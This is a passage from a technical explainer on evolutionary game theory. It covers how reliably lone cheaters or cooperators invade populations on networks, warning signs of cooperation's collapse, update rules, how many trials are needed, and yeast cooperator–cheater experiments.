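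A population can return quickly after a perturbation and still have a high risk of collapse. The table gives average return times for the donation game in a well-mixed population of 100 under the Moran process, with the same settings as the earlier worked example. The times were calculated from the kind of formula that Traulsen and Hauert derive for the duration of an invasion.

| Invader | ψ | Average return time (steps) |
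|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.01 | 423 |
| Cheater, averaged payoffs | 0.0159 | 415 |
| Cooperator, averaged payoffs | 0.0058 | 418 |
| Cheater, summed payoffs | 0.64 | 47 |
| Cooperator, summed payoffs | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 125 |

With averaged payoffs, the cheater is almost three times as likely to take over as the cooperator, but the return times are nearly the same. With summed payoffs, return time ranks the populations' stability incorrectly. The all-cooperator population removes failed cheaters faster than any other population in the table removes its failed invaders, yet it is by far the easiest to overturn. A cheater with such a large advantage fails only if the random draw removes it almost at once. Newcomers rarely copy a lone cooperator, so it usually stays alone until the random draw removes it, which takes 100 steps on average.

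Cavaliere and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect the opposite pattern in their evolving networks. Many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a critical transition. Researchers have observed this critical slowing down in laboratory populations of yeast and cyanobacteria before they collapsed. If the loss of cooperation is a similar transition, failed cheaters should take longer to disappear as q approaches the point of collapse.

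### The four warning signs of 2016

Cavaliere and colleagues recorded four quantities in each trial of their persistence experiment:

- The return rate is 1 divided by the return time, or 0 if the cheater takes over.
- The maximum size is the largest number of cheaters during the trial, or 100 if they take over.
- The average degree is the average number of links per individual.
- The structural coefficient σ* compares the number of links between two cooperators with the number between a cooperator and a cheater.

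For each value of q, they plotted the median of each quantity over the 20,000 trials. They looked for trends up to the value of q at which persistence falls below 0.5, which they took as the start of the collapse. The main results are for weak selection (δ = 0.005) and strong selection (δ = 0.1).

The return rate fell before the collapse, as the theory predicts. The largest number of cheaters and the average degree rose, and σ* fell. These changes were generally earlier and larger under strong selection, and largest close to the collapse. The exception was average degree, which changed less near the collapse when selection was strong.

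Medians over 20,000 trials can show a clear trend that would not be visible in only a few invasions. Cavaliere and colleagues therefore also tested how consistent each trend was. They repeatedly drew one trial at random for each q and calculated Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 if the indicator always rises with q, −1 if it always falls and 0 if there is no relationship. On average, the direction of each indicator's trend was the same at every selection strength. Three indicators had stronger trends under strong selection, while average degree had the strongest and most consistent trend at every selection strength.

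In a second test, Cavaliere and colleagues measured how well each indicator predicts a fall in persistence. They compared pairs of q values and counted a sufficiently large change in the indicator between them as an alarm, which was correct if persistence was no higher at the larger q. By varying how large a change counted as an alarm, they calculated a score that is 1 for a perfect indicator and 0.5 for one that does no better than chance. They did this for data ending at various distances from the collapse.

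All four indicators were more accurate under strong selection than under weak selection, where σ* was generally the best. Average degree, which did best in the first test, was accurate only close to the collapse.

This reversal probably occurs because average degree rises with q whether or not cooperation is in danger. Under weak selection, persistence rises slightly before it falls, so an increase in links at low q is often a false alarm. Kendall's τ can't detect these false alarms because it compares the indicator with q, not with persistence. The second test is therefore more relevant for predicting a collapse.

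Part of the trend in the return rate also comes from how it is defined. Trials in which cheaters take over count as 0, so the median falls as ψ rises, even if failed cheaters disappear as quickly as before. This hardly matters when ψ is 2 per cent, but at 40 per cent the median describes an unusually slow recovery, since about five sixths of the failed cheaters disappeared faster. Similarly, counting every takeover as 100 pushes the maximum size up as ψ rises. The early part of both trends is therefore better evidence of slowing down than the steep part near the collapse.

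Cavaliere and colleagues acknowledge that slower return does not prove that there is a bifurcation, but they argue that it means the population is approaching conditions in which collapse is likely. This is reasonable for their network model, but the example with summed payoffs shows that it doesn't hold for every population. Using return time as a warning sign therefore requires knowing beforehand that it lengthens with the risk of collapse in that system.

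Where that is known, return time can be more practical than ψ, because it can be measured each time a community survives its cheaters. Cavaliere and colleagues propose testing this by adding cheating cells to a colony of bacteria that produce a shared good and measuring how long the cheaters last. They expect such tests to be much harder in other communities, where an observer would first have to tell cheaters from cooperators and then follow their interactions over time.

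## How the invader's position and the network change the result

An experimenter who adds cheating cells to a colony, as Cavaliere and colleagues propose, must decide where to put them and how long to let the colony grow first. Simulations require the same decisions, and experimenters have made them differently. The invasion probability ψ depends on these decisions as well as on the game, and in some networks changing them even changes whether a lone cheater or a lone cooperator does better.

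### How the invader enters

In the 2016 experiment, the cheater was a newcomer that copied its role-model's links but played the opposite strategy. In *Identification of influential invaders in evolutionary populations* (2019), Guoli Yang, Cavaliere and colleagues instead switched existing members of an all-cooperator network to cheating, choosing them either at random or by their position. In *Aiding the resilience of cooperation through the use of network rankings* (2024), Miles, Cavaliere and Yang switched one randomly chosen member. All three experiments used 100 individuals, summed payoffs and the exponential fitness formula.

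| | 2016 | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invaders | one newcomer | 1, 5, 10 or 50 members who switch | one random member who switches |
| Steps before the invasion | 1,000 | "a large number" | 10,000 |
| Trials per setting | 20,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| b and c | ratio of 3 | 10 and 3.33 | 9 and 8 |
| Cheater's fitness relative to a cooperator in its place (ten links, δ = 0.01) | depends on c | 1.39 | 2.22 |

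The last row shows why persistence values from different studies are hard to compare, even at the same δ. A cheater saves c on every link, so its advantage is much larger in the 2024 study, where c is higher. A figure caption in that paper also gives δ as 0.001 instead of 0.01, which would reduce the ratio from 2.22 to 1.08.

The 2016 and 2024 ways of introducing an invader give it about the same number of neighbours at the start. A settled network neither gains nor loses links on average, so a newcomer must add roughly as many links as the removal of a random member takes away. The neighbours may differ, because a newcomer's all come from the neighbourhood of one successful role-model. Choosing the best-connected member as the invader, as in some of the 2019 trials, makes a much bigger difference, because that cheater has far more cooperators to exploit from the start.

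### How long the network settles first

If the network hasn't settled, ψ partly reflects the starting network. The 2019 simulations started with an average of four links per individual, while the 2024 ones started with about 30 per individual, or 30 per cent of all possible links.

If payoff is ignored, the 2016 linking rule with p = 0.6 and q = 0.98 eventually produces a network that averages 20 links per individual, whatever average it started with. After 1,000 steps, however, a network that started with an average of four links has about 11, and one that started with 30 has about 25. At δ = 0.01 and c = 1, a cheater with 11 links is 12 per cent fitter than a cooperator in its place, and a cheater with 25 links is 28 per cent fitter. After 10,000 steps, the average in both networks is within 0.1 of 20 links.

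If the 2016 networks started out sparse, persistence near q = 1 was probably higher than it would have been in networks whose number of links had settled. At q = 1, about 14 per cent of the gap between the starting and final numbers of links would remain even after 10,000 steps.

Miles and colleagues used a different linking rule, so these figures don't apply directly to their networks. But 10,000 steps are enough to replace the whole population about a hundred times, compared with ten in the 2016 experiment.

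### Which members cheat

Guoli Yang and colleagues wanted to know which positions in a network are most dangerous for cooperation. For each number of cheaters and each value of q, they compared five ways of choosing the members who switch:

- Random placement gives every member the same chance.
- Degree ranking picks the members with the most links.
- Betweenness ranking picks the members that lie on the most shortest paths between others.
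- The clustered rule picks well-connected members that are close to cheaters it has already picked.
- The scattered rule picks well-connected members that are far from cheaters it has already picked.

The last two rules pick one member at a time and then recalculate everyone's score. A member's score starts as its number of cooperating neighbours. For each cheating neighbour, the clustered rule adds 1 + 0.1m and the scattered rule subtracts it, where m is the number of cheaters linked to that neighbour. For example, a member with six cooperating neighbours and two cheating ones, each of which is linked to one other cheater, scores 6 + 2.2 = 8.2 under the clustered rule and 6 − 2.2 = 3.8 under the scattered rule.

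With a single cheater, there are no earlier picks to take into account, so both rules choose the best-connected member, as degree ranking does.

Under weak selection (δ = 0.01), placement mattered most when there were few cheaters. In that case, at high q, randomly placed cheaters overturned cooperation less often than cheaters placed by any other rule. The differences were smaller with more cheaters, and with many cheaters the scattered rule caused the most collapses. Under strong selection (δ = 0.1), cheaters did best when placed by the clustered rule, especially when there were many of them in a network with low q.

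The best placement changes because the shape of the network changes. At δ = 0.01 and q = 0.8, the network is fairly dense and even. Cheaters earn nothing from one another, so they do better when each has its own cooperators to exploit. At δ = 0.1 and q = 0.2, a few hubs have very many links and most other members have few or none. The scattered rule then puts many cheaters where they can reach hardly any cooperators, while the clustered rule keeps them in and around the hubs.

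These differences must come from payoff. In this model, every member is equally likely to be removed, and if payoff did not matter, every member would also be equally likely to be copied. So n neutral invaders in a population of 100 would take over in n per cent of trials wherever they started.

Persistence measured with a randomly placed cheater is an average over all positions. It can be high even if a cheater in the best-connected position is likely to succeed, so it is a poor guide to a community where cheating tends to begin among the best-connected members.

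### How newcomers choose their partners

Miles and colleagues kept the cheater's position random and varied how the network forms. A newcomer decides whether to link to its role-model and to each of the role-model's neighbours, based on two signals about each one.

The private signal is an imperfect guess about whether the candidate cooperates. The program draws a random number with a mean of −0.5 for cooperators and 0.5 for cheaters and a variance of 0.5, and the guess is favourable if the number is below a threshold. The public signal does not depend on the candidate's strategy. Some rules base it on network position, favouring candidates that are above or below average in number of links, betweenness or eigenvector centrality, which is higher for those with well-connected neighbours. Another rule gives a favourable signal at random 80 per cent of the time.

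The newcomer links to the candidate if both signals are favourable and doesn't if neither is. If only one is favourable, it links with a probability of 0.25 or 0.75, depending on how much weight the experimenters gave that signal.

Rules that favoured candidates with many links or high eigenvector centrality produced the densest networks and the highest payoffs. However, these networks recovered from a cheater least often, and usually took longer when they did. Favouring poorly connected candidates had the opposite effect. Miles and colleagues recommend favouring candidates with low betweenness as a compromise, because this gave moderate payoffs and cooperation still usually survived.

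Payoffs and recovery times were compared at a threshold of 1.6, where the private guess is favourable for almost every cooperator but also for about 94 per cent of cheaters, so newcomers can hardly tell the two apart. The differences between the rules therefore come almost entirely from how many links each rule creates and between whom. This agrees with the 2016 finding that dense networks of cooperators are prosperous but easy to invade.

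The recovery ratio in this study is what the 2016 paper calls persistence. Miles and colleagues tested only cheaters invading cooperators, so their results don't show whether cheating is harder to overturn than cooperation. Rules that help a lone cheater could also help a lone cooperator. In the 2011 simulations, for example, the most prosperous networks collapsed often but recovered quickly.

In an earlier study, *Information cascades and the collapse of cooperation*, Yang, Csikász-Nagy and colleagues (2020) ran the linking model with both kinds of invader for 10⁸ steps, with mutation and a benefit-to-cost ratio of 1.25. When newcomers used only the private signal, the best threshold for cooperation depended on selection strength. Cooperators' long-run share was highest under weak selection when newcomers linked readily, even though they then also accepted many cheaters, and under strong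 selection when newcomers were cautious. A linking rule that makes cooperation easier to invade therefore doesn't always make it less common in the long run.

### The order of death and birth on a fixed network

In the evolving networks above, a newcomer can copy anyone. On a fixed network, individuals stay where they are and a strategy can spread only to neighbouring places. The result then depends on how neighbours compete for a place. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, compared three update rules for networks in which everyone has k neighbours:

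- In death-birth updating, a random individual dies and its neighbours compete to fill the place, with chances proportional to fitness.
- In imitation updating, a random individual either keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour's, again with chances proportional to fitness.
- In birth-death updating, an individual reproduces with a chance proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour.

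"A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs and social networks" reports that, under weak selection in a large population, a lone cooperator is more likely to take over than a neutral invader if b/c > k with death-birth updating, or b/c > k + 2 with imitation. Here b is the benefit of cooperation, c is its cost, and k is the number of neighbors each individual has. Under the same conditions, a lone cheater is less likely to take over than a neutral invader. With birth-death updating, selection opposes the cooperator however large the benefit is.

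Suppose a cooperator and a cheater are competing for the place of a neighbour that has just died. Copies spread locally, so cooperators tend to live near other cooperators. Apart from the empty place, the cooperator has on average one more cooperating neighbour than the cheater. It therefore receives b more but loses ck, so it has the advantage if b > ck.

In birth-death updating, a neighbouring cooperator and cheater compete at the boundary. Not counting each other, the cooperator again has one more cooperating neighbour than the cheater. But the cheater also neighbours the cooperator it is competing with, so both receive the same benefit and only the cooperator bears the cost of cooperating.

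The table shows how much the update rule matters for 100 individuals in a ring, each with two neighbours. It uses b = 3, c = 1, δ = 0.01, summed payoffs and exponential fitness. The invader's descendants always form one unbroken stretch of the ring, so the exact formula for ψ still applies.

| Update rule | One cooperator takes over | One cheater takes over | Cooperators' long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|
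| Death-birth | 1.52% | 0.61% | 71% |
| Imitation | 0.68% | 1.42% | 32% |
| Birth-death | 0.31% | 2.35% | 12% |

Every row has the same game, network and neutral benchmark of 1 per cent, but the cooperator does better than the cheater under the first rule and worse under the other two. The benefit-to-cost ratio of 3 is above the threshold of 2 for death-birth updating but below the threshold of 4 for imitation.

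Ohtsuki and colleagues tested the condition b/c > k in simulations of lattices, random networks and networks with hubs, running a million trials per setting. The condition was necessary for selection to favour cooperation, but not always sufficient. It fit the simulations better in the larger populations, and worst in irregular networks with an average of ten links.

Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, replace k in the condition with an "effective degree" for networks whose links differ in strength but add up to the same total for everyone. *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates* (2024) finds that in large irregular networks the required ratio is close to the average number of links per individual if everyone updates equally often. The ratio is lower if well-connected individuals update less often than their poorly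 connected neighbours.

Under birth-death updating, weak selection never favours cooperation on a network where everyone has the same number of neighbours, however many cooperators there are at the start and wherever they are placed (Chen, McAvoy and Nowak, 2016, *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*).

### Placement on a fixed network

Yang, Cavaliere and colleagues, the group that ranked invaders in evolving networks, repeated the comparison on fixed networks in *Ranking the invasions of cheaters in structured populations* (2020). They used death-birth updating and made 30 per cent of the population cheaters at the start, a much larger disturbance than a single invader. They tested the five earlier placement rules and a sixth, k-shell ranking, which picks members near the core of the network.

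No rule was best in every case. Degree ranking generally caused the most collapses under weak selection, and the clustered rule did so under strong selection. Random placement usually did worse than most other rules, especially in networks with hubs.

In the stag hunt, each strategy does best against itself. When this game was played on networks with hubs, stronger selection made the collapse of cooperation less likely if the cheaters started in random places and more likely if they started in the hubs.

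However, some of the effect of placement here has nothing to do with cheating. Under death-birth updating, an individual gets a chance to spread whenever a neighbour dies, so if payoff plays no role, its chance of becoming the ancestor of the whole population is proportional to its number of links. In a random network with an average of four links per member, like the one Yang and colleagues used, the best-connected 30 per cent of members have about 48 per cent of the links. Neutral invaders in those positions would take over in roughly 48 per cent of trials, compared with 30 per cent if they were placed at random.

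In one study, choosing cheaters by rank increased the number of collapses in random networks and networks with hubs, even under extremely weak selection. It made little difference in lattices, where everyone has the same number of links. Measuring how much cheaters gain from their strategy therefore requires a separate neutral benchmark for each placement rule.

### Uneven links and the origin of mutants

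Under birth-death updating, cooperators cannot have an advantage when all links are equally strong and everyone has the same number of them. With unequal links, birth-death updating can favour cooperation even if the benefit is barely larger than the cost. Chowdhury (2026), in *The resource cost of cooperative invasion*, calculates how unequal the links have to be for six individuals in a line. An individual's offspring replaces a neighbour with a probability proportional to the strength of the link between them, and payoffs are averages over partners, weighted by link strength.

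Individuals 1 to 6 stand in a line, and the five links between neighbours have strengths Q, q, 1, q and Q, where Q is much larger than q and q is much larger than 1. Individual 2 sends nearly all its offspring to individual 1, because their link is so strong, and hardly ever replaces individual 3. Individual 3 sends most of its offspring to individual 2. It therefore often replaces individual 2 but is rarely replaced itself. Individual 4 is protected in the same way.

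If a cooperator arises in one of the two protected places, its strategy usually spreads to the two individuals outside it before the other half of the line can affect them. Three cooperators then compete with three cheaters. Each cooperator earns about b − c and each cheater about 0, so the cooperators have the advantage whenever b is larger than c.

Real links are not infinitely unequal, so the cooperators need a somewhat larger benefit. Chowdhury compares the takeover probabilities of a lone cooperator and a lone cheater under weak selection. If the invader is equally likely to start in any of the six places, the cooperator does better when approximately

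b/c > 1 + 6/q + 82q/(3Q).

The term 6/q comes from copies that cross the middle link, and the other term comes from the outer individuals replacing the protected ones. Increasing q makes the first term smaller but the second larger, so Q has to increase as well.

Suppose that cooperation should win at b/c = 1 + ε, with ε small. The two terms may then add up to at most ε. Chowdhury measures the cost of a network by its contrast, the strength of the strongest link divided by that of the weakest, which here is Q. The contrast is lowest when each term uses half of ε:

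- 6/q = ε/2 gives q = 12/ε.
- 82q/(3Q) = ε/2 then gives Q = 656/ε².

The requirement is stricter if mutants arise among newborns, because newborns appear only where someone has been replaced. Replacement is rare in the protected places, so few mutants start there. The second term becomes 50q²/(3Q), and the best division of ε assigns two thirds to the first term and one third to the second. This gives q = 9/ε and a contrast of 4,050/ε³. Chowdhury proves that no other set of link strengths on this line can do better, to leading order as ε approaches zero.

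At b/c = 1.1, the exact calculation gives a contrast of about 71,000 for uniform arrival and 4.7 million for newborn mutants. So the protection that lets a cooperating group survive also makes it hard for a cooperating mutant to appear in the right place.

How mutants arise can also change the benefit that a network requires. As ε approaches zero, the network that needs the least contrast under uniform arrival allows cooperation at b/c close to 1, but it requires a ratio of about 7.5 with newborn mutants. A small share of uniform arrivals removes most of the difference in required contrast. For example, if a tenth of the mutants arrive uniformly, the required contrast again grows as 1/ε², at about 4,256/ε².

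The neutral benchmark also depends on how mutants arise. A neutral invader that is equally likely to start anywhere takes over with probability 1/6. In the network with the lowest threshold for newborn mutants, a neutral newborn takes over with probability of only about ε/54 (about 0.002 at ε = 0.1), because newborns start in the protected places with probability 1/(3q) and about half of those take over.

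The same distinction applies to evolving networks. In the 2024 paper, a randomly chosen member switches strategy, so the invader is equally likely to start at any position, while in the 2016 paper the cheater is a newborn. The difference should have a much smaller effect in these networks, because members are removed at random and no position protects its occupant.

Chowdhury's results for the line depend on averaging payoffs. With summed payoffs, cooperation can also win on a six-site line, but the paper's example needs quite different link strengths and a benefit-to-cost ratio of about 14.

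### The cheapest, fastest and easiest network to measure

In Chowdhury's model, a perturbation experiment requires time as well as contrast. With uniform arrival and no selection, a trial takes about q update steps on average, which is 12/ε steps in the network that needs the least contrast. With more contrast, q can be smaller, and the average falls towards 6/ε. For example, at a contrast of 1,000/ε², the fastest network that still meets the target has q = 7.6/ε.

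However, neither the cheapest nor the fastest network is suitable for measuring the cooperator's advantage. Both only just meet the target, so the cooperator and the cheater have the same takeover probability to leading order. To show that the cooperator does better, an experiment needs a network in which the two probabilities differ enough to detect.

At a contrast of 1,000/ε² and under weak selection, the difference between the two probabilities is largest at q = 14.8/ε. The total time needed to measure it is shortest at about q = 13.2/ε. Lowering q to this value reduces the difference by about 3 per cent but shortens each trial by about 11 per cent, so the total time falls by about 6 per cent.

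The measurement can require millions of trials. With b/c = 1.1 and a contrast of 100,000, the largest difference between the two probabilities is about 0.0003. Chowdhury calculates that about 17 million trials are needed for this difference to be twice the statistical error. With a contrast of 500,000, the difference is about 0.003, and about 160,000 trials are enough.

The measurement also takes much longer as the benefit approaches the cost. If the contrast stays at a fixed multiple of its minimum, the difference shrinks in proportion to ε, so the number of trials grows as 1/ε². The length of each trial grows as 1/ε, so the total time grows as 1/ε³, or about eightfold when ε is halved.

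These figures assume that all trials are independent. A simulation can compare the two invaders more precisely by using the same random draws for a cooperator among cheaters and a cheater among cooperators in the same place. Without selection, the two runs are identical except that the strategies are swapped, so their difference has no random error. Under very weak selection, most of the error still cancels.

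## How many trials are needed, and what if neither strategy wins

A lone invader usually fails, so even thousands of trials may produce few takeovers, which limits how precisely a perturbation experiment can measure ψ. The method also assumes that every trial ends with one strategy extinct, but this can take impractically long in some games and may never happen in a laboratory culture.

### What 20,000 trials can show

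With n independent trials, the standard error of the estimate of ψ (the typical size of its chance error) is √(ψ(1 − ψ)/n). If ψ is 0.01, the neutral benchmark for a population of 100, then 20,000 trials produce about 200 takeovers and a standard error of about 0.0007. With 1,000 trials, there are about ten takeovers and the standard error is about 0.003, so an estimate of 0.007 or 0.013 would not be surprising.

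For small ψ, the relative error depends almost entirely on the number of takeovers. It is about 10 per cent with 100 takeovers and 30 per cent with ten. Measuring a neutral invader's ψ to within 10 per cent therefore takes about 10,000 trials in a population of 100 and about a million in a population of 10,000.

The 2024 study of linking rules used 1,000 trials per setting, so its standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points. This is precise enough to show that some rules make cooperation much easier to invade than others, but not to compare a persistence close to 0.99 with the neutral benchmark.

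The small peak in persistence that Cavaliere and colleagues found under weak selection is harder to judge. They estimated persistence at 51 values of q. If cheating made no difference at any of them, the true value would be 0.99 everywhere, but the highest of the 51 estimates would typically be about 0.9916 by chance, so a single point at that height would mean little. A persistence of 0.998 would be convincing, because it corresponds to about 40 takeovers, compared with the 200 expected by chance. Several neighbouring points above 0.99 would also be better evidence than one high point.

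### What "uninvadable" can mean

Suppose that 20,000 trials each introduce one cheater, and none takes over. If each cheater has a chance ψ of taking over, the probability of this result is (1 − ψ)²⁰⁰⁰⁰, which drops below 5 per cent once ψ exceeds about 0.00015. The result therefore rules out larger values of ψ with 95 per cent confidence, but it can't show that ψ is zero. In general, n trials without a takeover put ψ below about 3/n at the same confidence level.

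In a population of 100, a ψ below 0.00015 would be strong evidence that cooperation is protected, since a neutral invader succeeds at least 67 times as often. But calling cooperation "uninvadable" would still be too strong. Under the exponential formula, a cheater always has some chance of being copied and a cooperator always has some chance of being removed, so any invader could take over by luck. With ψ at 0.00015, cooperation would have a 50% chance of collapsing by the time about 4,600 cheaters had appeared. At the 2011 mutation rate of one mutant per 10,000 steps, that would take 46 million steps, less than half the length of one of the 2011 simulations.

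Much of the plateau that Cavaliere and colleagues call uninvadable falls well short of even this case. Persistence there is about 0.99, so roughly 200 of the 20,000 cheaters took over.

### Comparing the two directions

Comparing a cheater's ψ with a cooperator's takes more trials than estimating either one, because both estimates contain chance error. The usual standard is an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5 per cent risk of reporting one that does not exist. By this standard, distinguishing a ψ of 0.010 from one of 0.011 takes about 163,000 trials in each direction. Distinguishing 0.010 from 0.012 takes about 43,000, and 0.010 from 0.020 about 2,300. With 20,000 trials in each direction, an experiment would detect the difference between 0.010 and 0.011 only about one time in six.

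But such a small difference seldom matters. With equal mutation rates, it would give the two strategies long-run shares of 48 and 52 per cent. In the well-mixed example with averaged payoffs, where the probabilities were 0.0159 and 0.0058, about 1,650 trials in each direction are enough to show that the cheater does better. With summed payoffs, the cooperator's probability is too small to measure, but a few thousand trials would show that it is far below the benchmark.

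### Trials that have not finished

Trials that end in a takeover are rare and much longer than the rest. Antal and Scheuring (2006) show in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations* that a neutral takeover in the Moran process takes N(N − 1) update steps on average, which is 9,900 for N = 100. A neutral invader that fails in a population of that size disappears after 423 steps on average. An experimenter who sees thousands of short trials and a few very long ones may want to stop every trial at a maximum length.

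This is risky because a large share of the eventual takeovers would come from the unfinished trials. The table shows the effect for a neutral invader in a population of 100, calculated exactly for the Moran process. The true ψ is 0.01.

| Maximum length (steps) | Unfinished trials | Estimate of ψ if unfinished trials count as failures | Estimate of ψ if they count as takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
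| 5,000 | 2.2% | 0.0014 | 0.0233 |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 0.0061 | 0.0141 |
| 20,000 | 0.1% | 0.0095 | 0.0105 |
| no limit | none | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |

Dropping the unfinished trials gives almost the same estimate as counting them as failures, although it sounds more neutral. With a limit of 5,000 steps, only 2.2 per cent of trials are unfinished, but dropping them gives an estimate one-seventh of the true value. About 39 per cent of the unfinished trials would have ended in a takeover, compared with 0.14 per cent of the finished ones.

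For persistence, the same limit would turn a true value of 0.99 into 0.9986, so the population would appear to resist a cheater that has no advantage or disadvantage. The error also depends on selection strength, because takeovers are faster when the invader has a large advantage. With summed payoffs, b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.01, a successful cheater takes over a well-mixed population of 100 in only about 1,000 steps on average, so a limit of 5,000 steps would cut off almost no takeovers. Using the same limit at every selection strength could therefore overstate persistence under weak selection. Running every trial to its end, as the definition of ψ requires, avoids this error.

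Antal and Scheuring found that in a well-mixed population, takeovers by cheaters and by cooperators take the same number of steps on average, even if one strategy succeeds far more often. In the example with summed payoffs, a cooperator's takeover would therefore also take about 1,000 steps, though it practically never happens.

Short and long takeovers occur in the same proportions for both strategies. This is because reversing any path by which one strategy spreads from a single individual to the whole population gives a path of the same length for the other strategy. Reversal changes the probability of every path by the same factor.

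A limit on trial length therefore removes the same fraction of takeovers from both sides. If unfinished trials count as failures, both probabilities are too low, but their ratio is correct, and so is the long-run share calculated from it. Comparing either probability with 1/N is still wrong. This argument holds only if the number of invaders fully describes the state, so it doesn't apply to evolving networks.

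When a step limit is unavoidable, an experimenter can report two estimates, one counting every unfinished trial as a failure and the other counting them all as takeovers. With a limit of 5,000 steps, the estimates are 0.0014 and 0.0233, a range that contains the true value but is too wide to be of much use. At 20,000 steps the range is narrow. In a well-mixed population, the experimenter can also correct for the limit exactly by scoring each unfinished trial as φ(k), the chance of a takeover from the k invaders it has reached.

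### When each strategy does better while it is rare

In the snowdrift game, longer trials do not solve the problem. Suppose that getting home is worth 3 to each driver and clearing the road costs 2, which the drivers share if both shovel. Two cooperators then earn 2 each. When a cooperator meets a cheater, the cooperator earns 1 and the cheater earns 3. Two cheaters earn 0 each. These payoffs are the same as in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, except that a cooperator facing a cheater earns −1 in the donation game.

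That change gives each strategy the higher payoff when it is rare. A lone cheater among cooperators earns 3 while the cooperators earn 2, and a lone cooperator among cheaters earns 1 while the cheaters earn 0. Hauert gives the stable share of cooperators as (S − P)/(T + S − R − P), where R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, T for cheating a cooperator, S for cooperating with a cheater and P for mutual cheating. With these payoffs, the share is (1 − 0)/(3 + 1 − 2 − 0), or one half. Selection pushes the population back towards this mixture from either side.

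In a finite population, chance eventually eliminates one strategy, so ψ still has an exact value. The table gives this value for a well-mixed population with averaged payoffs and exponential fitness. With δ = 1, one extra unit of payoff doubles an individual's fitness.

| Population | ψ of one cheater | ψ of one cooperator | Average steps to a takeover | Average steps to a neutral takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
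| 20 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 1,170 | 380 |
| 50 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 270,000 | 2,450 |
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 2 billion | 9,900 |

The takeover probabilities hardly change with population size, but a takeover takes more than 7,000 times as long when the population doubles from 50 to 100. Antal and Scheuring prove that in games with a stable mixture this time grows exponentially with population size, although one strategy's takeover probability can approach a fixed value well above zero.

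The cheater's 39 per cent chance of winning combines two events very far apart in time. In a population of 100, about half of lone cheaters die out early. In the other half of cases, cheaters spread until they make up about half of the population, and the two strategies then coexist for about two billion steps, or 20 million replacements of the whole population. When coexistence ends, the cheaters win about four times out of five. They have this advantage because individuals don't play against themselves, so a cooperator has one fewer cooperator to play against than a cheater has.

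Over a million steps, cheaters would almost always either vanish or persist without taking over. If the experimenter stopped there and dropped the unfinished trials, the estimate of ψ would be close to zero. Counting those trials as takeovers would instead give about 0.5. Neither estimate matches the value of 0.39, which would itself be a poor description of what happened.

Running the trials to the end is not practical either. At a million steps per second, 20,000 trials would take about 230 days. Skipping the steps that leave the numbers of each strategy unchanged saves a lot of time when there is one invader, but here it would only halve the total, because about half of all steps in an even mixture change the numbers.

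An experimenter can sometimes recognise this situation from the two invasion probabilities. Antal and Scheuring calculated how long takeovers last in about 50,000 random games at each population size up to 100. Whenever lone invaders of both strategies were more likely to take over than a neutral invader, their takeovers were at least as slow as neutral ones. They offer this as a conjecture, but it fits the snowdrift example, where both probabilities are far above 1/N. Two high invasion probabilities may therefore mean that neither uniform population would last long and that a mixture would replace it.

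Coexistence affects the duration most. If at least one uniform population is stable in the ordinary ESS sense, the average time grows only in proportion to N ln N. This includes games like Tit-for-Tat against cheaters, in which both uniform populations are stable and takeovers are rare but quick when they happen. The exponential slowdown caused by coexistence may not appear in small simulations. In some games with a stable mixture, Antal and Scheuring found that takeovers were faster than neutral ones in small populations, and that the slowdown appeared only in larger ones.

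### Cheaters that settle in: yeast on table sugar

Cooperators and cheaters can coexist in budding yeast. Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, grew the yeast on sucrose. Cooperating cells carry the gene SUC2 and make invertase, an enzyme that splits sucrose into glucose and fructose outside the cell membrane. The producer captures only about 1 per cent of these sugars, and the rest diffuse away to other cells. The cheaters were a strain without the gene.

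Below a certain density of cooperators, there is little glucose in the liquid, and cooperators grow faster than cheaters because they keep 1 per cent of the glucose they make. Above that density, glucose is plentiful, and cheaters grow faster because they don't use resources to make the enzyme.

Sanchez and Gore grew the cells in small wells for 23.5 hours, diluted a sample 667-fold into fresh liquid, and repeated the cycle. The two strains carried fluorescent proteins of different colours so that a machine could count them. In one experiment, 60 cultures with different densities and shares of cooperators went through five cycles. In another, 60 cultures started close to the expected equilibrium and ran for eight days. Together with a third experiment, these gave 180 trajectories of how the density and the share of cooperators changed from day to day.

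Cultures that started with too few cells died out, while the others spiralled towards a mixture in which cooperators made up 8.6 per cent of the cells. This mixture held about 57,800 cells per microlitre, compared with 59,600 in a population of cooperators alone. The all-cooperator population lies well inside the region of starting points that lead to this mixture, so Sanchez and Gore conclude that cheaters entering that population would spread without causing it to collapse.

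A perturbation experiment has no defined score when cooperators and cheaters coexist. In a model where one strategy always wins, cooperation survives exactly when the cheaters fail, so persistence measures both. In the yeast, the cheaters succeeded and cooperation also survived. Persistence would be 1 if it counted cultures that still had cooperators, and 0 if it counted cultures that had got rid of their cheaters.

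In cultures below the survival boundary, cooperators became more common while the whole population died out, which can't happen in a population of constant size. An experimenter who recorded only the share of each strategy would have seen cooperation recovering.

Cheaters hardly reduced the size of the population but made it much more fragile. Sanchez and Gore diluted cultures 32,000-fold on a single day and then returned to the normal routine. All six all-cooperator cultures survived, and all six mixed cultures died out. If the six survivals had been distributed at random among the 12 cultures, a split this complete would occur 1 time in 462. In tests at ten dilution strengths, mixed populations could withstand a shock only about a fifth as large as all-cooperator populations could.

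The speed of a change also mattered. When the daily dilution rose from 667-fold to 1,739-fold in one step, all six all-cooperator cultures survived but only one of six mixed ones did. When it rose in two steps, with ten days at an intermediate level, all 12 cultures survived. This is because the mixture lies close to the survival boundary, so a sudden change can move the boundary past it, while a slow change gives the population time to shift to a new mixture.

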